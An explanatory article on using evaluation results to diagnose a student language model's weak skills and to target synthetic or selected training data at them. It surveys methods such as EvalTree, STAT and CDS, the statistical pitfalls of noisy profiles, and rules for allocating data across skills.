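# Using Evaluations to Choose Training Data Where a Student Model Is Weak

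## What the method is and where it came from

Developers of language models often use test results to decide what to train a model on next. They test the model, look for skills or behaviours where it fails, get new training examples aimed at those failures, train the model on them, and test it again. The model in training is the *student*. A *teacher* is another model, usually a stronger one, that diagnoses the student's errors or writes training examples for it. An *evaluation* is a set of test items or scenarios with a rule for scoring the answers. *Synthetic data* are examples that a program produces, rather than ones people wrote or recorded. Much recent work on the method relies on synthetic data, but developers can also pay people to write the missing examples or draw more from an existing collection.

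Developers ordinarily alternate between training and testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says they do this until a model meets the desired specifications. The method described here uses more than the overall test score. The developer looks at the individual items the student got wrong and uses them to decide what the new data should contain.

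### The stages of training

A language model is trained in several stages, each with its own kind of data. In *pretraining*, it processes a very large amount of text and adjusts its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to better predict the next word or piece of a word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a *base model*, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on prompts paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. The score may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer.

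Repeating pretraining for every weakness a test finds would be too expensive, so the method is mostly used in the later stages of training. These stages differ in which weaknesses they can fix. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the technique, reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If the student fails a type of problem on every try, all its attempts earn the same zero, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. The developer then needs to start with worked solutions or easier problems.

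Some developers now add a stage called *mid-training* after pretraining, typically using 100 to 500 billion words and word-pieces of curated text, weighted towards mathematics, science and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement-learning method greatly improved the reasoning of a Qwen model (from Alibaba) but failed entirely on a Llama model (from Meta). The guide attributes the difference to mid-training, because the Qwen model already checked and corrected its own work and the Llama model did not. Two student models with the same low score may therefore need different training data.

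### One round of the loop

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has an evaluation of 200 questions, half arithmetic and half geometry. The student gets 90% of the arithmetic right and 45% of the geometry, a gap that can't be seen in its overall score of 67.5%. The developer reads the 55 geometry failures and finds that about 40 involve the areas of irregular figures, while the student does well enough on angles. A list of such low-scoring skills is the student's *weakness profile*.

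The developer can pay for 1,000 new training examples. It gives 800 to geometry, rather than an even 500, and most of those are about areas. The other 200 go to arithmetic so that the student does not lose the skill it already has. A teacher model receives a few existing geometry problems as patterns (*seed examples*) and writes new problems with worked solutions, and a checking step removes those with wrong answers. After retraining, the developer evaluates the student on a *held-out test*, whose questions were not used to choose the data or to train the student. The student scores 65% on geometry and 89% on arithmetic.

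Any 1,000 decent mathematics problems might have raised the geometry score, so that gain alone does not show that the diagnosis helped. To check, the developer trains a second copy of the original student on a *static baseline*, which is the same amount of data produced without looking at the student's results. If this copy reaches 60% on geometry, 15 of the 20 points came from training on more data and only 5 from targeting the student's weakness.

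A *round* is one pass through testing the student, choosing data and retraining. The *outer loop* is the repeated cycle of rounds, and it runs outside the student. Researchers, a separate program or the student itself can choose the data.

Muller, Le and colleagues, in *Dynamic Knowledge Elicitation*, ran a small loop of this kind to build a model that answers classroom questions about Python programming. They first trained Gemma 2b, a Google model with two billion parameters, on 500 question-and-answer pairs. They then tested it on 1,500 other questions, which were never used for training, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini mark the answers. For each error, GPT-4o mini wrote and answered ten follow-up questions. The researchers removed duplicates, added the rest to the training set and retrained the student from scratch, planning to stop when no new questions appeared or the error rate fell below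 25%. Five passes produced about 20,000 examples. They also set aside 100 pairs for validation during training and 100 for the final test. Keeping these pairs separate was sound, but GPT-4o mini had also written their questions and it graded the final answers, so if it was wrong about something in Python, the error could have passed through every step unnoticed.

### Why the choice of examples matters

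A developer with unlimited data and computing time could train on everything without diagnosing the student model's weaknesses. When data and computing time are limited, it matters how much each example contributes. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* by the smallest number of examples a selection method needs to reach a target accuracy. The method that needs fewer examples is more *data-efficient*. On four tasks in mathematics and logic, random selection needed between 33% and 100% more examples than the best method that used information from the student model. They picked the best method separately for each task, which somewhat overstates its advantage over random selection.

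Small, well-chosen training sets sometimes beat much larger ones. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) gathers published results for one base model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On the full 2024 competition, the model solved 16.5% of problems before further training, 50.2% after training on 114,000 examples, 53.3% after training on a different collection of 59,000, and 56.7% after training on just 1,000 examples picked from those 59,000. On the hardest AIME questions, larger sets did better, with scores of 28.4% for 1,000 examples, 52.1% for 10,000 and 64.9% for a million. The collections differ in origin as well as size, so only the comparison between the 1,000 examples and the 59,000 they were picked from comes close to isolating the effect of selection.

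Dohmatob and colleagues explain the reversal with a mathematical model of a simple linear classifier. In this model, training on a small set of hard examples gives the lowest error when data are plentiful and the source of the training labels is accurate. When the source is poor, training on more data gives lower error, and a developer who must discard some examples should keep the easy ones. They then treat the base language model as the source, since it is strong on most AIME problems but weak on the hardest. If the result carries over from linear classifiers to language models, it complicates the method, because a small set of very hard problems may be the wrong training data for a skill on which the student scores 45%.

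### Active learning, boosting and curricula

The idea of choosing training data according to a model's weaknesses is much older than language models. *Active learning* developed because labelling data takes so much work. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that transcribing speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording lasts, and marking every speech sound 400 times as long. Labelling a random sample wastes much of that effort on items the model would have got right anyway. In the most common form of active learning, the model selects the items it is least certain about from a large unlabelled pool, people label them, the model retrains, and the process repeats. In Settles's example of sorting online posts about baseball from posts about hockey, a classifier trained on 30 labelled posts was 81% accurate when it chose the posts by uncertainty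 and 73% accurate when they were chosen at random. The method uses uncertainty instead of error because nobody can mark a prediction wrong before the item has a label.

*Boosting* starts from examples that already have labels, so it can use errors directly. The first provably efficient boosting algorithm dates from 1989. The best-known version, AdaBoost, followed in 1995, and its inventors, Freund and Schapire, describe it in *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (1999). Every training example has a weight. A simple classifier trains on the weighted examples, and the algorithm then multiplies the weight of each example it got wrong by √((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the classifier's weighted error rate, and divides the weight of each example it got right by the same amount. With an error rate of 20%, the factor is 2. After rescaling, the misclassified examples' share of the total weight rises from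 a fifth to half, and the next classifier trains on that distribution. AdaBoost keeps all its classifiers and combines their votes, whereas the outer loop normally carries forward only the latest student. Freund and Schapire caution that boosting seems especially susceptible to noise. A mislabelled example keeps counting as an error, so it gains weight round after round. The outer loop runs the same risk if it chooses training data based on a student's apparent errors on faulty test items.

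The closest precursor to the outer loop comes from computer vision. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio trained a face detector on a set of faces and a small random set of backgrounds, ran it on more images, added its false alarms to the backgrounds and trained it again. This is called *hard-example mining*. In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) describe it as alternating between searching for errors with the model fixed and training with the data fixed. By 2016, detectors built on deep neural networks needed hundreds of thousands of small updates, and pausing to search for errors slowed their training.

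Shrivastava and colleagues therefore moved the selection inside the training run. At each update, their program scored all of the roughly 4,000 candidate regions in two images and trained on the 128 or so with the largest errors. This raised one detector's average precision on a standard benchmark by 2.4 points over the usual sampling rules. Training data for language models can also be selected either between runs or within one. Between runs, a developer can inspect failures, commission new examples and check them before the student sees any. Within a run, software has to react quickly, usually by changing how often the student sees existing examples.

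Active learning, boosting and hard-example mining all focus training on what the learner finds difficult. *Curriculum learning* instead starts with easy examples and gradually raises the difficulty, an idea that goes back at least to Jeffrey Elman in 1993. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) tested it in *Curriculum Learning*. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It generalised best when it spent the first half of its training time on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Part of the benefit could have come from seeing more images in total, so they also trained a network on both sets mixed together from the start. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum. They also suggested that a learner should concentrate on examples near the frontier of its abilities, "neither too easy nor too hard". Many later methods for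 language models favour examples of this intermediate difficulty over the most frequent failures.

### When teacher models could write the examples

Active learning and hard-example mining usually select from existing material. If the pool holds few geometry problems, knowing that the student is weak at geometry does not help much. Researchers tried early on to have programs create new items, with poor results. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a network composed images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that people could not recognise as any symbol.

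Large language models removed much of that obstacle because they can write both readable problems and their answers. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Self-Instruct*. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, showed the language model GPT-3 eight task instructions at a time as patterns for writing new ones, and filtered out any that overlapped too closely with existing instructions. This yielded about 52,000 instructions. After training on its own output, GPT-3 went from 6.8 to 39.9 on a measure of how closely its answers matched reference answers across 119 unfamiliar tasks. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 200 instructions, 92% described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples were valid in every part, and the most common errors were in the outputs. GPT-3 improved anyway because it could barely follow instructions beforehand, so examples in the right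 format taught it a good deal even when the answer was wrong. Such flawed examples would be less useful to a student model that already follows instructions and needs correct geometry.

*From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys how language models have changed active learning. The steps are the same (start with some data, choose a query, obtain a label, train, and stop when the budget runs out), but a model can now write the query, label it, or do both. The search is therefore no longer limited to a fixed pool of examples. The budget must now cover the cost of running the model as well as human annotators' time.

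*Self-Instruct* generated varied tasks without using the student's test results. Later methods use those results to decide what data to generate. Kessler and colleagues have the student attempt a set of seed problems. They then select some of these by a score such as the student's uncertainty and ask the teacher for new problems modelled on them. *CRAFT* (2026) turned diagnosed weaknesses directly into requests for data, generating 40 prompts for each weak capability. It held the training budget at 1,000 examples for both targeted and random data, so that a difference in results could not come from quantity.

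*Know What You Don't Know* (2026) describes EvoSyn, a system that runs the loop for three rounds. The student was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the teacher was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. After the first round, the student's failures clustered in tasks with many actions that change a system's state, so the second round produced more of those tasks. As the weaknesses changed, later data shifted towards tasks that depend on reading information and deciding what to do with it. The score rose from 0.607 after the first round to 0.655 after the second and 0.726 after the third. Another version started from the same first-round data and also ran for three rounds, but without feedback from the student. Its score went from 0.607 to 0.627, then fell to 0.613.

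## Finding where the student is weak

The EvoSyn loop could aim its second round at tasks that change a system's state because it kept the student's result on every task. An average score doesn't show which kinds of task the student fails. For example, *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solves 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

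GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are only one point apart on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) broke the results down by skill and found Claude 16.7 points ahead on microeconomics and 11.1 points behind on contract law.

Item-level results give one score per item, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To build a weakness profile from them, the developer groups items that test the same skill, calculates the student's accuracy on each group, and chooses the accuracy below which a group counts as a weakness. Grouping is the hard part because many benchmarks have categories, such as "algebra", that are too broad to guide what a teacher model writes, and logs of real conversations have no categories. Narrower groups make for clearer instructions, but the narrowest may contain very little data, as *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) points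 out.

### Sorting test items into a tree of skills

EvalTree builds a tree that runs from broad skills to narrow ones, so it doesn't have to choose one level of detail. GPT-4o mini first reads each test item with its correct solution and writes a short phrase describing the skill the item requires, without the item's particulars. An embedding model then converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists.

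Next, a clustering algorithm groups items with similar numbers. It tries dividing the items into two to ten groups and keeps the division with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own group than to the nearest other one. It then divides each group the same way, and stops when no division scores above zero. Finally, GPT-4o mini works up from the single items, writing a description of each group that summarizes the groups inside it. Each group is a *node* of the tree, and the groups directly inside it are its *children*.

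No step so far uses the student's answers, so a developer can reuse the tree for another student or a later round. The program now calculates the student's accuracy at every node and runs a binomial test. With a threshold of 40%, for example, the test calculates how likely a score this low or lower would be if the student's true accuracy were 40%. The node counts as weak if that probability is under 5%. A node with 20 items counts as weak if the student gets three or fewer right (15%), and a node with 200 items if the student gets about 68 or fewer right (34%). A node with five items can't count as weak even if the student gets all of them wrong, because a student with a true accuracy of 40% would do that 7.8% of the time.

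A second rule decides which of the weak nodes go into the profile. The program starts at the top of the tree and takes a node if it passes the test and all its children with at least 20 items pass too. Otherwise it moves down. If the student is weak at algebra overall but good at the four basic operations, "algebra" would be misleading, so the program moves down and may take "abstract algebra" instead. It skips everything beneath a node it has taken, so the weaknesses in the profile never overlap.

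The 5% limit applies to each node separately. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for running the test on many nodes, so a large tree will produce some false alarms. They leave the developer to account for this when setting the threshold.

The EvalTree paper tests whether its method finds real weaknesses by inventing results for an imaginary model with ten known ones. This model solved an ordinary MATH problem 70% of the time. In one version, each planted weakness that a problem involved multiplied that chance by 0.2, so a problem involving one weakness had a 14% chance of being solved. When EvalTree named ten weaknesses, on average 71% of the problems that tested them involved a planted weakness, compared with 48% and 35% for TextDiff and QualEval, two earlier methods that produce flat lists. EvalTree's coverage of the planted weaknesses was lower, at 81% against 95% and nearly 100%. The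 flat lists got their high coverage from broad entries such as "solving linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations", which include many problems the model could already solve.

Diagnoses of real students are harder to check because nobody knows the students' true weaknesses. Chen and colleagues instead tested whether a diagnosis stays the same on new items. They took 3,000 items from each of four benchmarks, built trees from half of the items, ranked the weak nodes by severity, and ranked the same nodes again using the other half. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. EvalTree's correlations ranged from −0.87 to 1.00 across five strong models, and 12 of the 19 that could be calculated were below 0.5.

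Chen and colleagues think the trouble is that EvalTree groups items by meaning alone. Two items can have very similar descriptions even when the student finds one easy and the other impossible. In their method, TIDE, a language model proposes several ways to divide the items without seeing any results, and a program keeps the division that best separates success from failure. For a single student, the program measures this separation by the drop in variance. A group of items that the student gets half right has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a division produces two equal halves on which the student scores 90% and 10%, each has a variance of 0.09, so the drop is 0.16. If the student scores 50% on both halves, the drop is zero because the division hasn't separated success from failure. TIDE's correlations were all between 0.70 and 1.00. These results come from TIDE's inventors, who were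 comparing it with rival methods, but splitting the items in half is a sensible check for any profile and takes little work.

### Training on the weaknesses the tree found

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether EvalTree's profile helps choose training data. The students were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for MATH and DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B for DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. They used 4,000 MATH problems for the diagnosis and another 1,000 for the final test. For DS-1000, they used 600 and 400. With the threshold at 40%, EvalTree found nine weaknesses on MATH and five on DS-1000.

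To make each new example, their program picked one of these weaknesses at random and showed GPT-4o mini five existing problems from that node. GPT-4o mini then wrote a new problem and solved it. Other copies of the student also trained on 128 examples, which GPT-4o mini wrote from either the weaknesses that TextDiff or QualEval found or a general description of what the benchmark covers. The researchers repeated each training run with five random seeds.

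Llama's accuracy on MATH rose from 48.70% to 52.42% with EvalTree's guidance, 2.5 times the gain of about 1.5 points from the general description. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy on DS-1000 rose from 29.20% to 36.90%. EvalTree's data beat data from both flat-list methods on both benchmarks.

The standard errors across the five seeds are small, at 0.28 and 0.34 points, but they cover only the differences between training runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that repeating a test with new seeds misses the noise from the choice of questions. With 1,000 questions, this noise alone gives a score near 50% a margin of about 3 points either way. The margin on a difference is narrower when both students answer the same questions, but a lead of 2.2 points over general guidance is still only moderate evidence. Building the tree with a different clustering algorithm left the MATH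 result about the same (52.88%) but lowered the DS-1000 result to 33.36%.

The researchers trained one more copy of the student on problems taken directly from the diagnostic set, and the copy trained on EvalTree's synthetic problems did slightly better. They warn that the directly sampled problems have "an inherently unfair advantage" because they come from the same distribution as the test. Developers collecting new data usually don't have such problems to train on. This comparison is therefore a reference point, and the evidence for targeting comes from comparing EvalTree's copy with those trained on other synthetic data.

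A low-scoring node can also point to a fault in the evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models, including Alpaca 13B, on a node about communication in sensitive contexts. At least 19.5% of the requests in that node were toxic, compared with 4.7% overall. When exactly one of the two answers was toxic, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time. GPT-4 was losing votes because it refused toxic requests. If a developer had generated data to fix this "weakness", the model would have learned to comply with them.

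### Finding the step that went wrong

EvalTree identifies the kinds of question a student gets wrong, but the student may have failed at only one step of the solution. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student that correctly wrote an ellipse in standard form, then made a mistake when solving the equation that followed. A developer who looks for training problems similar to the failed one will find more problems about ellipses, but the student needs practice solving equations.

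The STAT method first finds questions that are difficult for the student, without using an answer key. A reward model trained to judge mathematical working scores each step of the student's solution. A question counts as difficult if the final step or the average step scores 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scores 0.7 or less. This filter can flag a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. In a check on a small Qwen model, it flagged 92% of the wrong answers, but 30% of the answers it flagged were right. A rule that needs much less computation, which flags a question when five attempts all give different answers, was about as accurate overall (79.8% against 78.0%).

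GPT-4o mini, the teacher, then reads the student's solution to each difficult question and picks the skills the student lacked from a list of 128. He et al. call the result the *Missing-Skill-Profile*. They ran this step on 500 difficult questions, and the teacher listed two or three missing skills for each. Their students had already trained heavily on MATH, yet the most common skills in the profile were elementary, such as solving equations, manipulating algebraic expressions and basic arithmetic.

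STAT has two versions. STAT-Sel reweights existing data. For every missing skill on every difficult question, it draws five problems that use the skill from MATH's training set, so a skill that appears often in the profile gets more problems. STAT-Syn creates new data. It shows the teacher three of these training problems, asks for two new ones with three solutions each, and keeps a new problem only if at least two of its solutions reach the same answer. Both versions produce 9,500 question-and-answer pairs.

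He and colleagues compared the two versions with several other ways of choosing data. The table gives each student's accuracy on MATH, in per cent.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| MATH training set (plain fine-tuning) | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| MATH training set with solutions rewritten by the teacher | 45.2 | 56.6 |
| Hardest MATH training problems only | 45.6 | 56.7 |
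| Existing problems similar to the difficult questions | 46.0 | 57.5 |
| New problems modelled on those similar problems | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| STAT-Sel | 51.5 | 58.4 |
| STAT-Syn | 50.2 | 59.4 |

The most informative comparison is between STAT-Sel, which matched problems by missing skill, and a method that matched them by overall similarity, measured with an embedding model. Both started from the same difficult questions and selected the same amount of data from the same training set. Llama scored 5.5 points higher when problems were matched by skill. Qwen scored only 0.9 points higher, which is within the margin of error of about 1.5 points for a test of this size. STAT-Syn had a larger advantage with Qwen, 3 points over its embedding-based counterpart.

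Reinforcement learning on the same training set widened this difference between the students. After it, the original Llama model scored 45.4%, and a copy first trained on STAT-Sel data scored 52.2%. For Qwen, the figures were 61.6% and 62.8%, so reinforcement learning alone could provide most of what STAT-Sel had added. The researchers ran all their evaluations with a single seed and chose the learning rate for each method by its accuracy on MATH, so small differences in these results mean little.

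The profile came from the MATH test set. He et al. split its 5,000 problems at random, using 1,000 for the diagnosis and 4,000 for the scores in the table, so no student was scored on a problem used in its profile. But both parts contain the same mix of skills in the same style. The diagnosis was therefore fitted to the kind of exam the student later took, which makes results on other tests useful. With STAT-Sel, Llama's score rose from 73.0% to 80.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 33.3% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME competition. The AIME gain is only three more problems out of 30, and a problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded.

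The student's profile depends heavily on the teacher's labels, so two teachers could give the same student rather different profiles. When GPT-4o mini reviewed its own labels of missing skills, it judged 70% of them correct. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the missing skills itself, it agreed with only 43% of GPT-4o mini's labels. He and colleagues consider that significant agreement for such a detailed list of skills, and the training still worked.

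Several other methods rely less on a teacher's reading of each failure, or describe failures differently:

- *CRAFT* uses grading criteria that experts have already written, such as whether an answer cites the controlling statute. Its finance data contain 629 prompts but 10,806 criteria, and the student passes or fails each one separately, so a single answer can reveal both strengths and weaknesses.
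- *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts failures from 35 datasets by type of error instead of by topic.
- *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) replaces the teacher's list with skills derived from the student model. Training on examples chosen this way improved results on a 500-problem version of MATH by up to 20% over random selection.

People can also label the skills by hand. The DataEnvGym paper, which describes a testbed for software that generates training data, compares these labels with inferred ones.

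### Borrowing from school testing

Teachers of human students have the same difficulty, since a wrong answer to a question that needs three skills doesn't show which one the student lacks. Educational researchers developed *cognitive diagnosis* for this problem. They make a table with a row for each question and a column for each skill, mark which skills each question needs, and use a student's right and wrong answers to estimate which skills the student has mastered.

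*CDS* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. Its teacher model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, tags each question with its *knowledge components*, such as geometry or percentages. CDS assumes that a right answer shows mastery of every component in the question and a wrong answer shows mastery of none. The student's accuracy on percentages is therefore the share of questions tagged "percentages" that it got right. If the student makes a percentage error in a geometry problem, its geometry score falls too. To compensate, the teacher also reads each wrong answer and identifies the components at fault, much as in STAT. CDS generates data from both diagnoses. It also treats a component as weak if few questions test it, even when the student answers those questions well. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the tagging involves "significant randomness and subjectivity".

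CDS runs the diagnosis on the training part of each benchmark and keeps the whole test part for scoring, unlike the method of He and colleagues. On GSM8K, it raised Qwen1.5-7B-Chat from 54.00% to 64.54% and Llama3-8B-Instruct from 62.02% to 73.14%. A rival method generated the same number of examples, 2,000, as variations on the questions the student had failed. It left Qwen at 53.82% and lowered Llama to 55.76%. Diagnosis can't account for the whole difference, because CDS also rewrites, combines and filters its examples. Before the rewriting and combining, Qwen had reached 61.84% with 1,300 examples.

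The full version of DINA, the educational model behind CDS, gives each question a *slip* probability, the chance that a student with all the needed skills still gets it wrong, and a *guess* probability, the chance that a student who lacks at least one of them gets it right. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses this version to estimate the probability that the student has mastered each skill, and generates data for the skills with the lowest probabilities.

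Suppose a multiple-choice question requires one skill. A student who has the skill slips and answers wrong with probability 0.1, and a student who lacks it guesses right with probability 0.25. If the developer starts out thinking the student is equally likely to have or lack the skill, a right answer raises the probability of mastery to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.25), or 78%. A wrong answer lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.75), or 12%. One answer isn't conclusive, but the developer can keep updating the estimate with more questions on the same skill.

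### How much of a profile is chance

All of these methods search through many skills for the lowest scores, and some scores will be low by chance. Suppose a developer tests a student on 40 skills with 20 items each, and the student's true accuracy is 60% on every one, so no skill is weaker than the others. The probability of getting 8 or fewer items right out of 20 is 5.7%, so the student will score 40% or less on about two of the 40 skills, with an average of about 37% on those skills.

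If the developer then tests those two skills again with 20 new items each, the expected score is 60%, so the student seems to have improved by more than 20 points without any training. This is *regression to the mean*, the usual tendency of a group picked for its extreme scores to score closer to average the next time. A developer who had trained the student on those two skills between the tests would probably have credited the new data with the improvement. A static baseline guards against this mistake, because a student trained on untargeted data would show the same improvement there.

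More items per skill make such false alarms much rarer. When the true accuracy is 60%, the 95% margin is about 21 points either way with 20 items and about 7 points with 200. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so ten times as many items cut it by only a factor of about three. With 200 items, a skill with 60% true accuracy would almost never score 40% or less by chance, but the developer would need 8,000 items to cover the 40 skills. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports similar margins in practice, 6 to 8 points for categories with 159 and 183 items.

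The usual formula for the margin of error on a score relies on the central limit theorem, which *Position* (2025) advises against using with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. An exact calculation for a score of 8 out of 20 gives a range from 19% to 64%, so the developer can't tell whether the student is very weak at the skill or ordinary.

Published profiles can be based on groups this small. STAT's 500 difficult questions have two or three missing skills each, which gives 1,000 to 1,500 labels, or an average of about ten for each of the 128 skills and fewer for the rare ones. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points lower than GPT-5.2 on large-number computation, although the two models' overall scores on that benchmark were within a point of each other. A difference of seven correct answers in a group of 17 questions would produce that figure. If the group was that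 small, the drop could be much smaller on new questions.

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measured how far such results shrink. It reanalysed tests in which AI agents attempted tasks with and without an added "skill", a package of instructions. It used some of the trials to pick out cases where the skill seemed to make the agent worse, then checked those cases in a trial it had held back. The average loss was 56.2 points in the trials used for picking and 9.9 points in the held-back ones, a reduction of more than four-fifths. The remaining loss was probably real, since its 95% interval, a loss of 2.7 to 16.8 points, excluded zero.

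*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found a similar mixture when comparing successive versions of models. Scores mostly rose on items where the old version had scored low and mostly fell on items where it had scored high, as expected from regression to the mean. But Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while Qwen 3 got worse at law, and chance alone would not be expected to concentrate the declines in a different subject for each model family.

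Developers can reduce the noise by having the student answer each item several times. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, took eight answers per item and raised this to sixteen when the result was ambiguous. How much this helps depends on where the noise comes from. If the student has a 60% chance of getting each item right, eight answers to each of 20 items are as informative as single answers to 160 items, and the margin of error falls from 21 points to about 8. If it always gets 60% of possible items right and always gets the rest wrong, repeating the questions adds nothing, and developers can reduce the noise only by writing more items.

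Another option is to skip small groups. *CRAFT* considers a skill only if it has more than 30 grading criteria. This protects less than it seems to, because several criteria can come from the same prompt, and a single misunderstanding could make the student fail all of them.

A developer can also retest the apparent weaknesses on new items before paying for any data. In the example with 40 skills, the student has about a 0.3% chance of scoring 40% or less on an ordinary skill twice in a row, so the expected number of false alarms falls from about two per diagnosis to about one in every eight diagnoses. But the developer also misses more real weaknesses. If the student's true accuracy on a skill is 35%, it has a 76% chance of scoring 40% or less on one test of 20 items, but a 58% chance of doing so on two such tests.

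## Deciding how much data each weakness gets

A developer with a reliable weakness profile still has to decide how many new examples each skill should get. The *allocation rule* is the formula that turns measured weaknesses into shares of the data budget. EvalTree and CRAFT barely had one, since they gave every weakness about the same amount of data, whether the student was just below the threshold or failed almost every time. STAT-Sel came closer to a proportional rule by giving more problems to the skills most often missing.

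### Four rules and an example

The *pass rate*, p, is the fraction of the student's attempts at a problem that succeed. For a whole skill, p is the average over its problems, which is the student's accuracy. Most allocation rules build on one of these four:

- The error rule makes each skill's share proportional to its error rate, 1 − p.
- The p(1 − p) rule makes each share proportional to the pass rate times the error rate, which is largest when the student succeeds half the time.
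- The top-scoring rule ranks the candidates by some score, takes them from the top until the budget runs out, and gives the rest nothing.
- A uniform floor sets aside a fraction γ of the budget and splits it equally among all K skills, while another rule divides the remainder. If that rule gives a skill the share s, its final share is (1 − γ)s + γ/K.

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 new examples, and the student's accuracy on four skills is 95%, 70%, 40% and 5%. The error rates are 0.05, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, which add up to 1.90, so allocating examples in proportion to error rate gives the weakest skill 0.95/1.90 of them, or 500. The values of p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, are 0.0475, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.0475, which add up to 0.545, so allocating in proportion to p(1 − p) gives the weakest skill only about 87.

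| Allocation rule | Skill at 95% | Skill at 70% | Skill at 40% | Skill at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Error rule | 26 | 158 | 316 | 500 |
| p(1 − p) rule | 87 | 385 | 440 | 87 |
| Top-scoring skill only, by error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Top-scoring skill only, by p(1 − p) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Error rule with a 20% floor | 71 | 176 | 303 | 450 |
| p(1 − p) rule with a 20% floor | 120 | 358 | 402 | 120 |

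The top-scoring rule looks extreme here because it ranks whole skills. Developers normally use it to rank individual problems, and the top 1,000 problems can come from several skills.

The rules' allocations differ most for the skill at 5%. The error rule gives it 500 examples, while the p(1 − p) rule gives it 87, the same number as for a skill the student has nearly mastered.

### Why the weakest skill may teach the student little

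The p(1 − p) rule comes from reinforcement learning, where the student attempts each problem several times. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Many algorithms subtract the average score, p, from each attempt's score. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly the update reinforces or discourages that attempt. The advantage is 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. Since a fraction p of the attempts are right, the average squared advantage is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This average is zero if the student always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a pass rate of one half.

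Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, call this quantity *learnability*. They prove that, under some assumptions, the expected improvement from one small update can't exceed p(1 − p) times another factor. A high value therefore allows a large improvement but doesn't guarantee it. A model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning barely improved when they selected highly learnable problems for it.

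The argument is weaker for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores. This makes the average squared advantage 1 for any problem with mixed results, however hard it is. The only remaining drawback of very hard problems is that their results are rarely mixed. If a student with a 5% pass rate on a problem attempts it eight times, all eight attempts fail in 66% of cases, and the student learns nothing from them. With a 40% pass rate, this happens in less than 2% of cases.

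Foster and colleagues tested the rule by drawing four times as many problems as they needed, having the student attempt each one eight times, and training on the quarter with the highest learnability. Across five combinations of algorithm and training set, final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 points higher than with ordinary sampling. The student also reached the ordinary method's best score in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, although the extra attempts made each step slower (280 seconds instead of 220 in one setup).

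Moonshot AI used the error rule to train Kimi k1.5, sampling problems in proportion to 1 − p. In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with others by training Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 MATH problems with GRPO. The student's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.38% to 44.09% with random sampling, 44.66% with the error rule, and 45.52% with a rule that discards every problem the student always solves or always fails. Their own method, which chooses problems slightly above and slightly below the student's current level, reached 45.89%.

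Kong and colleagues attribute the error rule's weak results to its selecting many problems that the student never solves. The differences between rules are all small compared with the 20-point gain from random sampling, so the choice of rule mattered much less than whether the student was trained at all.

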